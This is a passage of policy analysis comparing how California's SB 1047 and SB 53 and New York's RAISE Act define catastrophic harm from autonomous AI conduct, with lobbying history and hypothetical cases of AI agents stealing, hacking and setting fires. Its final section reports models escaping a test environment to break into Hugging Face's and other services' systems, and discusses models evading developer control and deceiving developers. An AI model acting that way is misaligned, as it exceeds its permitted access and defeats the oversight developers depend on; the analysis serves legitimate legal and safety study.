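CalChamber's coalition has the strongest documented connection to the new phrase. It included TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, two trade groups for technology companies. Its letter, which the July analysis reprints and a later letter dates to 12 July, responded to the 8 July text. Comparing its complaints with the September text shows how much it got:

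| What the coalition raised in July | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|
| Existing software can commit a crime with "limited human intervention" | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| Existing software can "assist in a cyberattack" | assistance no longer counts |
| Three similar terms for risks and incidents are confusing | "dangerous capability" is gone |
| "Scheme" and "course of conduct" expand the definition | only "a single incident" remains |
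| Publicly available data should not count | excluded if a model's output is available elsewhere in similar form |
| Contributions that are not material should not count | excluded for harm involving other software |
| Blackmail and theft by deception should not count | extortion and theft by false pretense still count |

The changes to the bill match the coalition's criticisms too closely to be mostly coincidence, and the September analysis confirms that lawmakers narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. But the coalition criticised "limited human intervention" without suggesting a replacement or saying how much human involvement should take a crime outside the bill. The privacy committee had the coalition's letter before its July hearing and kept the phrase anyway, so something later persuaded lawmakers to change it.

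By September, CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association were thanking Wiener for "improvements". They did not raise the human-involvement phrase again in the parts of their new letter that the staff reprinted. They still opposed the bill unless it was amended, mainly because of its focus on large companies, penalties, reporting rules and whistleblower provisions. The staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

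The Chamber of Progress called the definition of catastrophic risk "vague and overreaching". It singled out one item, evasion of human control, as too abstract, but lawmakers kept it.

Encode was a sponsor, so its statement to CalMatters that Newsom's office helped shape the final amendments is good evidence that the office took part. But the statement does not connect the office to the phrase "no meaningful" human oversight. Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 also adds little. He criticised that bill for focusing on the largest models and ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings, but the passages that the staff quoted do not discuss how the bill defined autonomous crimes.

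Anthropic was not among SB 53's registered supporters in July, but it was by 11 September. Its letter of support mentions confidential summaries of internal risk assessments, a feature of the September rewrite, so the company was evidently describing the new text. The letter refers to catastrophic risk only in general terms and does not discuss human involvement. The July analysis does connect Anthropic to another change, in which the committee limited the bill to developers with revenues above $100 million. The company had recently used that figure in its own transparency proposal.

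Neither OpenAI nor Meta is listed as a registered supporter or opponent for either hearing. They could still have taken part in the negotiations, since companies can work through trade associations or speak to the governor's office directly. But no statement from either company in the committee's analyses or the floor analysis links that company to the new phrase.

The bill's sponsors, Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, backed it both in July and after the September amendments. They had no obvious reason to want a narrower clause, and Secure AI Project did not ask for one in its July letter. They may have accepted the change to keep the bill alive, but they do not discuss the change in their published statements.

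SB 53's final phrase looks like a combination of "no meaningful", from the RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, and "oversight, intervention, or supervision", from SB 1047. Wiener's side already had the nouns from SB 1047, so it needed only the adjective "meaningful" from New York.

The committee's staff probably did not supply the "no meaningful" wording. Both of their analyses compare SB 53 with the RAISE Act, but they link to New York's A print, which still had the wording "limited human intervention". In July, the staff supported adding outside audits to SB 53 by writing that the RAISE Act required them, although New York had removed that requirement in the B print. In September, they repeated that the act protected whistleblowers, another provision that New York had dropped. The staff were therefore still relying on the superseded text when California adopted "no meaningful". Whoever drafted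 the floor amendments may have read the newer text.

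## How did New York's clause come to match California's?

New York's clause matches California's because Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing almost the whole RAISE Act with the text of SB 53. She did so in December 2025, less than two weeks before her deadline to sign or veto the bill. The sponsors won back a shorter reporting deadline and several other provisions, but California's definition of harm remained. Press accounts of the talks describe no argument over the autonomous-conduct clause.

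### What companies and supporters asked for

Bores began consulting companies long before the bill passed. According to Transformer's October 2025 article *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, he had given the leading AI companies a draft a year earlier and a second one that December. He said some groups gave "very substantive engagement", while venture capital groups in California declined to mark up the text. Any surviving marked-up drafts would be the best evidence of what companies wanted from the harm clause.

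By the autumn, the public objections concerned the whole bill. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, and the Chamber of Progress asked Governor Hochul to veto it, and the Chamber wrote that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale". The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts in New York worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other bills. Some of its advertisements gave voters a form letter to send her. As Transformer described them, the advertisements were about startups and jobs, not the definition of harm.

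On the other side, labour groups, some startups and investors, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, but no specific request from them about the clause is well documented. When Newsom signed SB 53, the New York bill's sponsors stressed how similar the two were, describing their bill as "like California's new law" in New York State Senate's *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible* (2025). The similarity gave Hochul a reason to sign the RAISE Act, but it also made it easier to argue that New York could simply adopt California's text.

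### Hochul's first proposal

Hochul called up the bill on 8 December, which gave her until 19 December to decide, according to City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). City & State obtained her draft chapter amendment, which crossed out the legislature's entire text and replaced it with SB 53 "nearly verbatim". This is good evidence that her first offer included California's harm clause, although the article does not quote the clause.

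Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* describes the draft, based on accounts from two people who had seen it. The draft removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and capped fines at $1 million. It applied the heavier duties only to companies with revenues above $500 million, whereas the June text had based coverage on spending on computing. Companies that train powerful models but earn little would escape those duties. The draft also dropped a provision covering smaller models trained on a larger model's output, which was meant to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek.

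Legislators took the draft as a final offer. Three people with knowledge of the talks told City & State that neither side would compromise and that a veto looked likely if Hochul insisted on a straight copy.

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that AI companies and startups had been suggesting that the bill "more closely mirror SB 53". Julie Samuels, who heads the industry group Tech:NYC, told City & State that copying California's framework would create "a national standard". However, Lapowsky's sources said Hochul went further than Tech:NYC had wanted, because the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language in earlier talks. Both accounts can be true if Tech:NYC wanted SB 53's framework with a few of New York's provisions, though neither identifies those provisions.

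### Why she proposed it

The sponsors' side blamed political pressure. Fox News reported that Bores attributed the rewrite to Big Tech. In the week of the proposal, Leading the Future, a political committee funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began advertising against Bores, who was running for Congress. The committee had pledged $100 million to defeat candidates who favoured regulating AI. Hochul faced re-election in 2026, and one of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the committee had scared her.

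That is a guess by someone who opposed the rewrite, and Hochul's campaign received money from both sides. Bores had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for it. Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said donations had no effect on government decisions.

Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) wrote in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* that Hochul gave no public explanation, and thought the likely reason was that SB 53's framework seemed less exposed to an industry backlash. Strictly, she did give a reason in the approval memo she issued on signing, where she objected to obligations that were not specific enough. That objection fits the June text's ban on "unreasonable risk" better than its harm clause, which was no vaguer about human involvement than California's.

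### Did the federal threat affect the deal?

President Trump was preparing an executive order against state AI laws while Hochul and the legislators negotiated. He promised "One Rulebook" the same week she made her proposal. According to Fox News, her rewrite became public just before he signed the order. So the order can't have prompted the first draft, though the threat of it could have.

People on both sides used the federal dispute to argue for what they already wanted. Samuels presented a shared text as a substitute for action by Congress. Devoe said New York was leading "in the absence of federal leadership", and Hochul later wrote that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". Nobody involved is on record saying that New York adopted California's clause to avoid pre-emption, where federal law overrides state law.

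Copying California would have offered little legal protection. Phillips-Robins and Singer noted that a leaked draft of the order named SB 53 as an example of a "burdensome" law, although the published version did not. A federal law that overrode SB 53 would probably override a copy of it too. But a shared text did weaken the political case for pre-emption, which rested on the fear that companies would face different rules in every state.

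One provision of the amended act anticipates federal rules. It lets New York's regulator designate a federal standard for reporting incidents, and a developer that meets that standard satisfies the state's reporting duty. New York took this provision from SB 53 along with the rest, so it isn't evidence of a response to the order. The act also applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this limit may help the law survive a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that restricts state interference with interstate trade. The limit was already in the June text, so it isn't evidence of a response to the order either.

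### What the sponsors won back

Hochul signed the June text on 19 December, after the two sides had agreed on what would replace it. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) and the sponsors' statement, published by the New York State Senate, describe the main additions to California's text:

- Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, where SB 53 allows 15 days, and the time can start when they reasonably believe that one has happened.
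- Their published frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle risks. SB 53 asks how they "approach" them.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, oversees the law and can write regulations.
- The maximum fine for repeat violations is $3 million.

The sponsors did not recover the release ban, the test based on computing costs or the original fines of up to $30 million. The accounts of their gains also include no change to the harm clause. The sponsors' statement described the danger as AI "carrying out automated criminal activity", which would fit either version of the clause.

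Lawmakers removed outside audits and whistleblower protections from the bill in June 2025, before the deal, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes. Bores's office said they cut the whistleblower section because New York's Labor Law already protected most of the conduct it covered. Some accounts mistakenly attribute earlier cuts to the deal. For example, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison, lists both provisions among those the amendments removed.

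### From agreement to statute

Bores introduced A9449 on 6 January 2026, and Gounardes introduced its Senate counterpart, S8828, two days later. FastDemocracy's *A 9449* (2026) shows that the Assembly bill moved from the science committee to the codes committee on 21 January and to Ways and Means on 28 January. It was on the Assembly's floor calendar by 25 February, according to LegiList's *A 9449* (2026). Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report that the second chamber passed the legislation on 11 March. Hochul signed the Senate version, S8828, on 27 March.

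S8828, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), repeals the article that the June bill created and replaces it with a new one. The repeal and the new article take effect on 1 January 2027, but the section that postponed the old article's start date took effect immediately.

If the June text came into force on 19 March, its harm clause and release ban were law for eight days, until the postponement moved the old article's start date to the same day as its repeal.

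### The old and new definitions

| | June 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Defined term | "critical harm" | "catastrophic risk" |
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | more than 50 |
| Financial harm | at least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property" | more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property, excluding lost equity value |
| Adding up harm | no rule | "a single incident" |
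| Developer's activities | use, storage or release | development, storage, use or deployment |
| Human involvement | "no meaningful human intervention" | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| Crimes | any Penal Law crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and soliciting or aiding one | murder, assault, extortion and theft |
| Cyberattacks | only if they match such a crime | named in the clause |
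| Evading control | no separate item | a separate item, with no crime needed |
| Harm done by another person | must pass a three-part test | no special test |

The new list of crimes is much shorter. Suppose a model that runs an automated port uses the cranes to wreck $2 billion worth of ships and cargo while nobody is watching. The June text could have covered this as criminal mischief, New York's crime of damaging property. The new list contains no such crime, so the Attorney General would have to argue that the model had carried out a cyberattack or evaded control.

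The longer phrase about human involvement also narrows the clause, because a developer can now argue that an employee who only watched an agent provided meaningful oversight.

Other changes widen the definition. The casualty threshold falls by about half. Naming cyberattacks brings in computer crimes that New York defines by the offender's knowledge, which the June text, read literally, left out. Adding "development" restores roughly what the legislature removed in June when it deleted "creation", so the definition more clearly covers harm during training.

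The amendments also removed the three-part test for harm done by an "intervening human actor". That test protected developers, although the Future of Privacy Forum described it as part of a stricter liability regime. If a thief attacks people with a stolen model, for example, the state no longer has to show that the attack was a probable consequence of the developer's activities. It only has to show that the risk was foreseeable and material and that those activities would materially contribute to the harm. The amended act kept the provision from June that allows a developer to argue that someone else was responsible.

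New York therefore widened parts of its definition just as it removed the release ban, which had given the definition most of its force.

### Is the wording exactly the same?

The clause has the same words and internal punctuation in both states. In both, the human-involvement phrase has three nouns, with a comma before "or", and comes before both the cyberattack and the list of crimes. The item on evading control and the three exclusions also match. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the two definitions of catastrophic risk as the same.

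The two clauses differ only in house style. New York numbers the items with Roman numerals, separates them with semicolons and writes "fifty" as a word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes New York's definition with "50" and "($1,000,000,000)", neither of which is in S8828. California's drafters usually write a sum in words and then repeat it in figures.

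The same words can have different effects in California and New York because the two states define crimes differently. The June text referred to New York's Penal Law, while the new clause only names four crimes. New York has no general crime called theft. It calls the offence larceny and treats extortion and false pretenses as ways of committing it. A New York court would almost certainly read "theft" as larceny, but "theft by false pretense" is a Californian term.

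The two states' definitions of assault differ more. In California, assault is an attempt to injure someone, and recklessness is not enough. New York generally requires an actual injury, but injuring someone recklessly can count. If a model kept a factory running despite repeated alarms and an accident seriously injured 60 workers, New York's Attorney General could compare the model with a reckless manager and call its conduct assault, an argument that would be harder to make in California.

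This assumes that each court would look to its own state's criminal law, which is the natural reading, though neither clause specifies this. A New York judge might instead give weight to the aim of matching California.

### The lost incident trigger

The amended act drops the June text's reporting trigger for autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and uses SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident instead.

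The June text would probably have required a developer to report that a model asked to tidy some files had tried to copy itself to an outside server, even if the network blocked the attempt. The amended act would require the developer to report such an attempt only if the model had also deceived the developer to subvert its controls, in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

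Hochul's text would require reports only after harm had occurred, as Lapowsky wrote, except that deception is reportable even if it harms nobody. The sponsors' 72-hour deadline and "reasonable belief" standard made reports faster but did not restore the broader trigger. A developer must report when it has good reason to think that one of those four incidents has happened.

New York's new office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would help safety and transparency. It could try to use this power to require reports of unrequested autonomous behaviour without changing the harm clause, although a developer might object that legislators deliberately dropped that trigger. Cooley notes that California's law gives no similar power to the agency that administers it.

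### What remains of the release ban

The amended act drops the release ban and the June text's requirement of "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A large developer only has to describe how it considers its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and publish summaries of those assessments.

A weaker limit remains because large developers must comply with their own frameworks. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model that can carry out large thefts unsupervised, releasing one would break the law and could bring a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. But the company decides whether to make such a promise, and it can change its framework if it publishes a justification within 30 days.

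### Uniformity or weakening?

The case for uniformity is strongest for the harm clause. Because the definitions match, a company can use the same assessment for both states instead of checking each model against two lists of crimes, two casualty thresholds and two tests of human involvement. Phillips-Robins and Singer concluded that uniformity had spared developers a substantial extra burden.

That argument does not explain why the release ban was removed. SB 53 did not require anyone to release a dangerous model, so a company could have obeyed both laws by following the stricter one. Companies can handle different reporting deadlines the same way, and the negotiators did accept a difference there. Removing the ban and cutting the fines weakened New York's law.

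The sponsors' side objected to uniformity. One of Lapowsky's sources said that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and that Hochul's proposal would turn it into a ceiling. Lapowsky added that a copy would be largely redundant, since the big developers already had to obey California's law. She said it would mainly let New York's Attorney General punish violations too. A copy would still matter, because New York could act when California did not, and its law would remain if California repealed its own.

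After the deal, both sides claimed success. Hochul said New York was setting "the national standard for strong, sensible AI regulation". Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country and said the sponsors had fought back against an industry trying to write its own rules. Bores said they had "moved it beyond SB 53". The law does go further than SB 53 on deadlines, fines and oversight, but not in its autonomous-conduct clause.

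### The clause after March 2026

California's clause has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect a year later. The two will then match unless legislators amend them again. California's Department of Technology can recommend updates to SB 53's definitions, and New York's new office must include any recommended changes in its annual reports from January 2028, but only the legislatures can change the definitions.

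Other states have drawn on the same model. By February 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer, legislators in Michigan and Utah had introduced transparency bills that overlapped with SB 53. Illinois enacted a law, SB 315, in July 2026. A law can share SB 53's transparency duties without sharing its definition of harm, so the text of the Illinois act still needs to be checked for the autonomous-conduct clause.

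## Which harms would each version have covered?

SB 1047's final text would probably have covered all five of the invented cases below. SB 53 as enacted probably covers three of them, and the RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 covers two at most. But the later texts are not narrower in every way. SB 53 as enacted covers fatal fires that its July version left out.

The cases are:

- An agent with nobody watching steals $600 million from a bank.
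- A criminal directs a model, step by step, through a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of equipment at a Californian power company.
- The criminal gives an agent one instruction to attack the company and leaves, and the agent does the same damage alone.
- An agent at a payments company steals $2 billion from customers while an employee approves each of its steps without reading them.
- An agent that runs a hotel's systems, with nobody watching, sets fires that kill 60 people and do $80 million of damage.

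In every case, a large company trained the model and could have foreseen the danger, and the model's logs contain its plan for the crime. These assumptions avoid disputes about which companies the laws cover and whether a model can have intent.

The wording of SB 1047 comes from the California Legislature's February 2024 version and the final version it sent to the governor. For SB 53, the July 2025 wording comes from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, and the enacted wording comes from the act published by the California Legislature. The RAISE Act's June 2025 wording comes from the New York State Senate's B print. The amended RAISE Act shares a column with SB 53 because the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same definition.

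Each cell gives the result and the words or rule that decide it. An asterisk marks a result that depends on a term the text does not define.

| Case | SB 1047, February 2024 | SB 1047, final | SB 53, 8 July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted; RAISE Act as amended | RAISE Act, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised theft of $600 million | Probably*: "damage" | Yes: $500 million threshold | No: $1 billion threshold | No: $1 billion threshold | No: $1 billion threshold |
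| Cyberattack directed step by step | Yes, if "significantly more difficult" without such a model | Yes: separate cyberattack item | Yes: "assist in a cyberattack" | No: human-involvement phrase | No: human-involvement phrase |
| Cyberattack after one instruction | Yes: separate cyberattack item | Yes: separate cyberattack item | Yes: "conduct" a cyberattack | Probably*: "meaningful" | Uncertain*: "meaningful", and the rule on intervening human actors |
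| Theft of $2 billion with unread approvals | Uncertain*: "autonomously" | Probably*: "limited" | Uncertain*: "limited" | Probably*: "meaningful" | Probably*: "meaningful" |
| Fires that kill 60 people | Uncertain*: "damage", or the catch-all item | Probably*: "mass casualties" | No: more than 100 people | Yes: more than 50 people, and murder | No: 100 or more people |

### The theft and the fires

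The theft meets every version's conditions on the kind of crime and the lack of supervision, so coverage depends only on the amount. All five versions would cover the theft at $1.2 billion.

The February 2024 version of SB 1047 would probably have covered a bank robbery, but a developer could argue that the bank had lost money without suffering "damage". The final text mostly removes this argument by listing "property loss" among the possible results of the model's conduct.

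SB 1047's threshold would have risen with inflation, but SB 53's is fixed, so inflation lowers its real value each year. If prices rise by 3% a year, stealing property that is worth $600 million today would pass SB 53's threshold in about 18 years.

If a second theft took $600 million from a different bank three months later, the July version of SB 53 would probably cover the two thefts together as one "scheme, or course of conduct", and the June RAISE Act might too. SB 53 as enacted would probably treat them as two incidents, each too small to count.

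For the fires, the versions differ mainly in how they count victims. The February 2024 clause counted only damage, so a court would have to either value each of the 60 lives at $7 million or more to reach the threshold or rely on the catch-all item. The developer would reply that the drafters counted casualties only in the item on weapons, so they must have left them out of the others on purpose.

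The final text of SB 1047 covers "mass casualties" but gives no number. The Attorney General could point out that federal law defines a "mass killing" as three or more killings in one incident. The developer could answer that the term appears beside a $500 million threshold, so it must mean a disaster on a similar scale. A court would probably count sixty deaths as mass casualties on either reading, but it might not count six.

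The 2025 texts set numerical thresholds, so their results are clearer but change abruptly at the cutoff. Sixty deaths alone would be too few for the July version of SB 53 or the June RAISE Act. Both also count people with serious injuries, so the July version would cover the fires if another 41 people survived with serious injuries, and the RAISE Act would cover them if 40 did.

SB 53 as enacted requires only 51 victims, but its list of crimes does not include arson. It still covers the fires that kill 60 people, because California and New York both generally treat a killing in the course of arson as murder, even if the arsonist did not mean to kill. But it may not cover fires that seriously injure 110 people and kill nobody. The July version covers those fires, since arson is a "serious" felony in California. Under the enacted text, the Attorney General would have to show that they amounted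 to assault, which is harder if the agent meant only to burn the building.

### Cyberattacks directed by people

SB 1047 and the July version of SB 53 both had a separate item for cyberattacks that applied regardless of human involvement. SB 1047's item covered only attacks on critical infrastructure, which it defined as infrastructure whose loss would affect security, health or safety "in the state". If the criminal had attacked a power company in Texas, California's Attorney General would probably have had to rely on the catch-all item. Neither version of SB 53 has that limit.

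The February 2024 text also required that the attack be "significantly more difficult" to carry out without a covered model. This test would have been harder to meet the more closely a person directed the model. If a skilled hacker dictates every command, for example, the model may add little to what he could do with ordinary software.

SB 53 as enacted extended the human-involvement phrase to cyberattacks. That change removes the directed attack from the item, because the criminal chooses each step and his intervention is plainly meaningful. Other parts of the definition still cover a few directed attacks, but not this one.

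The item on "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" is the most likely to cover this case. Because the model obeys its user, the Attorney General would have to show that it evaded the developer's control. If the criminal had tricked the model into ignoring its safety training, the Attorney General could argue that the developer no longer controlled it. But the item covers evasion by the model, and here the criminal did the evading. The argument would be much stronger if the model went beyond its orders, for example by attacking a hospital that the criminal told it to leave alone.

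A directed attack may also include a period without direction. The harm must arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, but the definition does not require that act to cause all of it. If the criminal slept for six hours while the model carried on, the incident would involve an unsupervised cyberattack. The Attorney General could then try to count all $2 billion, including damage done while the criminal was awake. The developer would answer that only the harm from those six hours should count, which fits the clause's purpose better but its wording less well.

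The item on weapons could apply to an attack on a chemical plant. The act does not define "chemical weapon", so the Attorney General might argue that a plant's toxic gas becomes one when someone deliberately releases it. The item would still require the model to give "expert-level assistance" with the release. It would not cover an attack that only destroys equipment at a power company.

The June 2025 RAISE Act does not list evading control, but it covers "aiding and abetting", which SB 53 as enacted does not. Suppose a criminal asks a model for an attack program, the model writes it without further direction, and the criminal then runs it himself. The model wrote the program without meaningful human intervention, and doing so helped with a crime. The RAISE Act could cover this, although the state would also have to meet the three-part test for harm done by an intervening human actor. SB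 53's clause probably would not cover it, because writing the program is not itself a cyberattack.

### One instruction, then nothing

If a criminal gives an AI one instruction and leaves, the earlier California texts clearly cover the resulting attack. Under SB 53 as enacted, coverage depends on whether an instruction given in advance counts as meaningful "oversight, intervention, or supervision".

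A criminal's single instruction to launch an attack probably doesn't count as human oversight, since the criminal took no part in the attack once it was under way. The structure of SB 53's definition also supports this reading. If a single instruction were enough to exclude a crime, the clause would cover only crimes that nobody requested. A model that commits one of those will usually be evading its user's control, which a separate item in the definition already covers. Courts avoid readings that leave part of a statute with almost no effect.

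The answer could still depend on the length of the instruction. A one-sentence instruction to attack the company leaves every decision to the agent. A forty-page plan that names the targets, sets the order and provides for likely obstacles is closer to supervision in advance, and a developer could reasonably call that supervision meaningful.

The June RAISE Act's coverage is less certain because it has no separate item on evading control to support the same argument. The developer could also call the criminal an "intervening human actor" and argue that the three-part test applies. The state would reply that the agent inflicted the harm, and that a person whose involvement is too slight to be an "intervention" can't be an intervening actor either. That reply is sensible, but a court could interpret the two terms independently.

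### Approvals that nobody reads

An agent that waits for a person to click before each step is hard to call autonomous, even if it makes every decision. It is therefore uncertain whether the February 2024 text of SB 1047 would have covered harm caused by such an agent.

The final text of SB 1047 is easier to apply because it refers to oversight and supervision as well as intervention. Even if a thousand approvals count as substantial intervention, the employee's oversight was limited because he did not look at what he approved. On one reading, limited oversight alone satisfies the phrase. The July version of SB 53 mentions only intervention, so the developer's argument based on the number of approvals is stronger under that version.

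Under "no meaningful", the developer would argue that the employee could have stopped the theft at any step. The success of this argument depends on whether "meaningful" refers to a person's power to stop a model or to the use of that power. Evidence about the job would help a court decide. If the employee had two seconds for each payment and could see only a reference number, he had little power to stop the theft. If he had all the details and plenty of time but chose not to read them, the developer has a better argument, although the approvals still did nothing to restrain the agent.

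The same case tests the claim that replacing "limited" with "no meaningful" can only narrow a clause. The claim assumes that conduct without meaningful oversight always has limited oversight. This is correct if "limited" describes how much difference the oversight makes. If it describes the amount of oversight, unread approvals are a counterexample, because there are many of them and none is meaningful.

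A court would probably care more about the difference that oversight makes, since the clause is about models acting on their own, and in that case the claim holds. Even on the other reading, the change removes many more cases than it adds. It removes, for example, a theft in which an employee reads one payment in fifty and cancels any that look wrong, because his intervention is limited but meaningful.

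A court would very likely apply the old phrase to an agent acting with no human involvement at all. "Limited" could be read to require at least a little involvement, but that reading would exclude the clearest cases that the clause was written for.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

During an OpenAI test in July 2026, two of the company's models broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper for a hearing on 10 August, cites a Politico report that the models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. The models also reached accounts on several other online services before Hugging Face detected them.

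The models' conduct fits SB 53's definition well, assuming they were large enough to be frontier models. OpenAI could argue that a test is a form of supervision, but the models acted for days outside the environment it had set up. SB 53 does not define "cyberattack", though the word's ordinary meaning surely includes breaking into another company's systems. By leaving the test environment, the models also appear to have evaded their developer's control, which the definition covers whether or not anyone was supervising them.

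The same paper describes three other incidents, in which Anthropic's Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems after a badly configured test left the models connected to the internet. It is harder to say that those models evaded anyone's control, because Anthropic had left their internet access open by mistake. The item on unsupervised cyberattacks could still cover their access to the outside systems.

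The harm from the Hugging Face intrusion seems to have been far below every threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports no deaths or injuries and gives no figure for losses. To pass $1 billion, the models' 17,600 actions would have had to cause an average of about $57,000 of damage each. Even SB 1047's $500 million threshold would be an extraordinary loss for a partial break-in at one company and some accounts elsewhere.

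The intrusion matters more under the reporting rules. The February 2024 text of SB 1047 covered a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user had requested, which fairly describes several days of hacking. The final text and the June RAISE Act also covered unrequested autonomous behaviour if it was connected to an increased risk of critical harm, and a model's ability to break into a company by itself is good evidence of such a risk. The July version of SB 53 required a report if a loss of control damaged "rights in money or property", with no minimum amount, so Hugging Face's repair costs might have been enough.

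SB 53 as enacted probably does not require a report of the escape. The background paper summarises the duty as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damages. It omits the item on deception, which requires no harm and is the only one that might apply. That item excludes deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior", but the exclusion would probably not apply because OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking. However, the item requires that the models deceived OpenAI, and the paper describes only an escape, which a model can make through a gap in its controls without misleading anyone.

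The release bans in SB 1047 and the June RAISE Act would not have stopped the test either, no matter how broadly the bills defined harm. SB 1047's final text exempted use "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of a model, and the RAISE Act's definition of "deploy" left out evaluation. SB 1047 would still have required reasonable care to keep models from posing unreasonable risks, so the state could have asked whether OpenAI's precautions were good enough.

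Under SB 53, California could still learn about such an event, but more slowly, from the regular summaries of internal-use risk assessments that OpenAI must send to the state. The act does not define internal use, but if testing counts, a careful assessment would have to consider the intrusion. An escape that injures nobody can still make an attack that does a billion dollars of damage more foreseeable, but the company itself judges whether it does.
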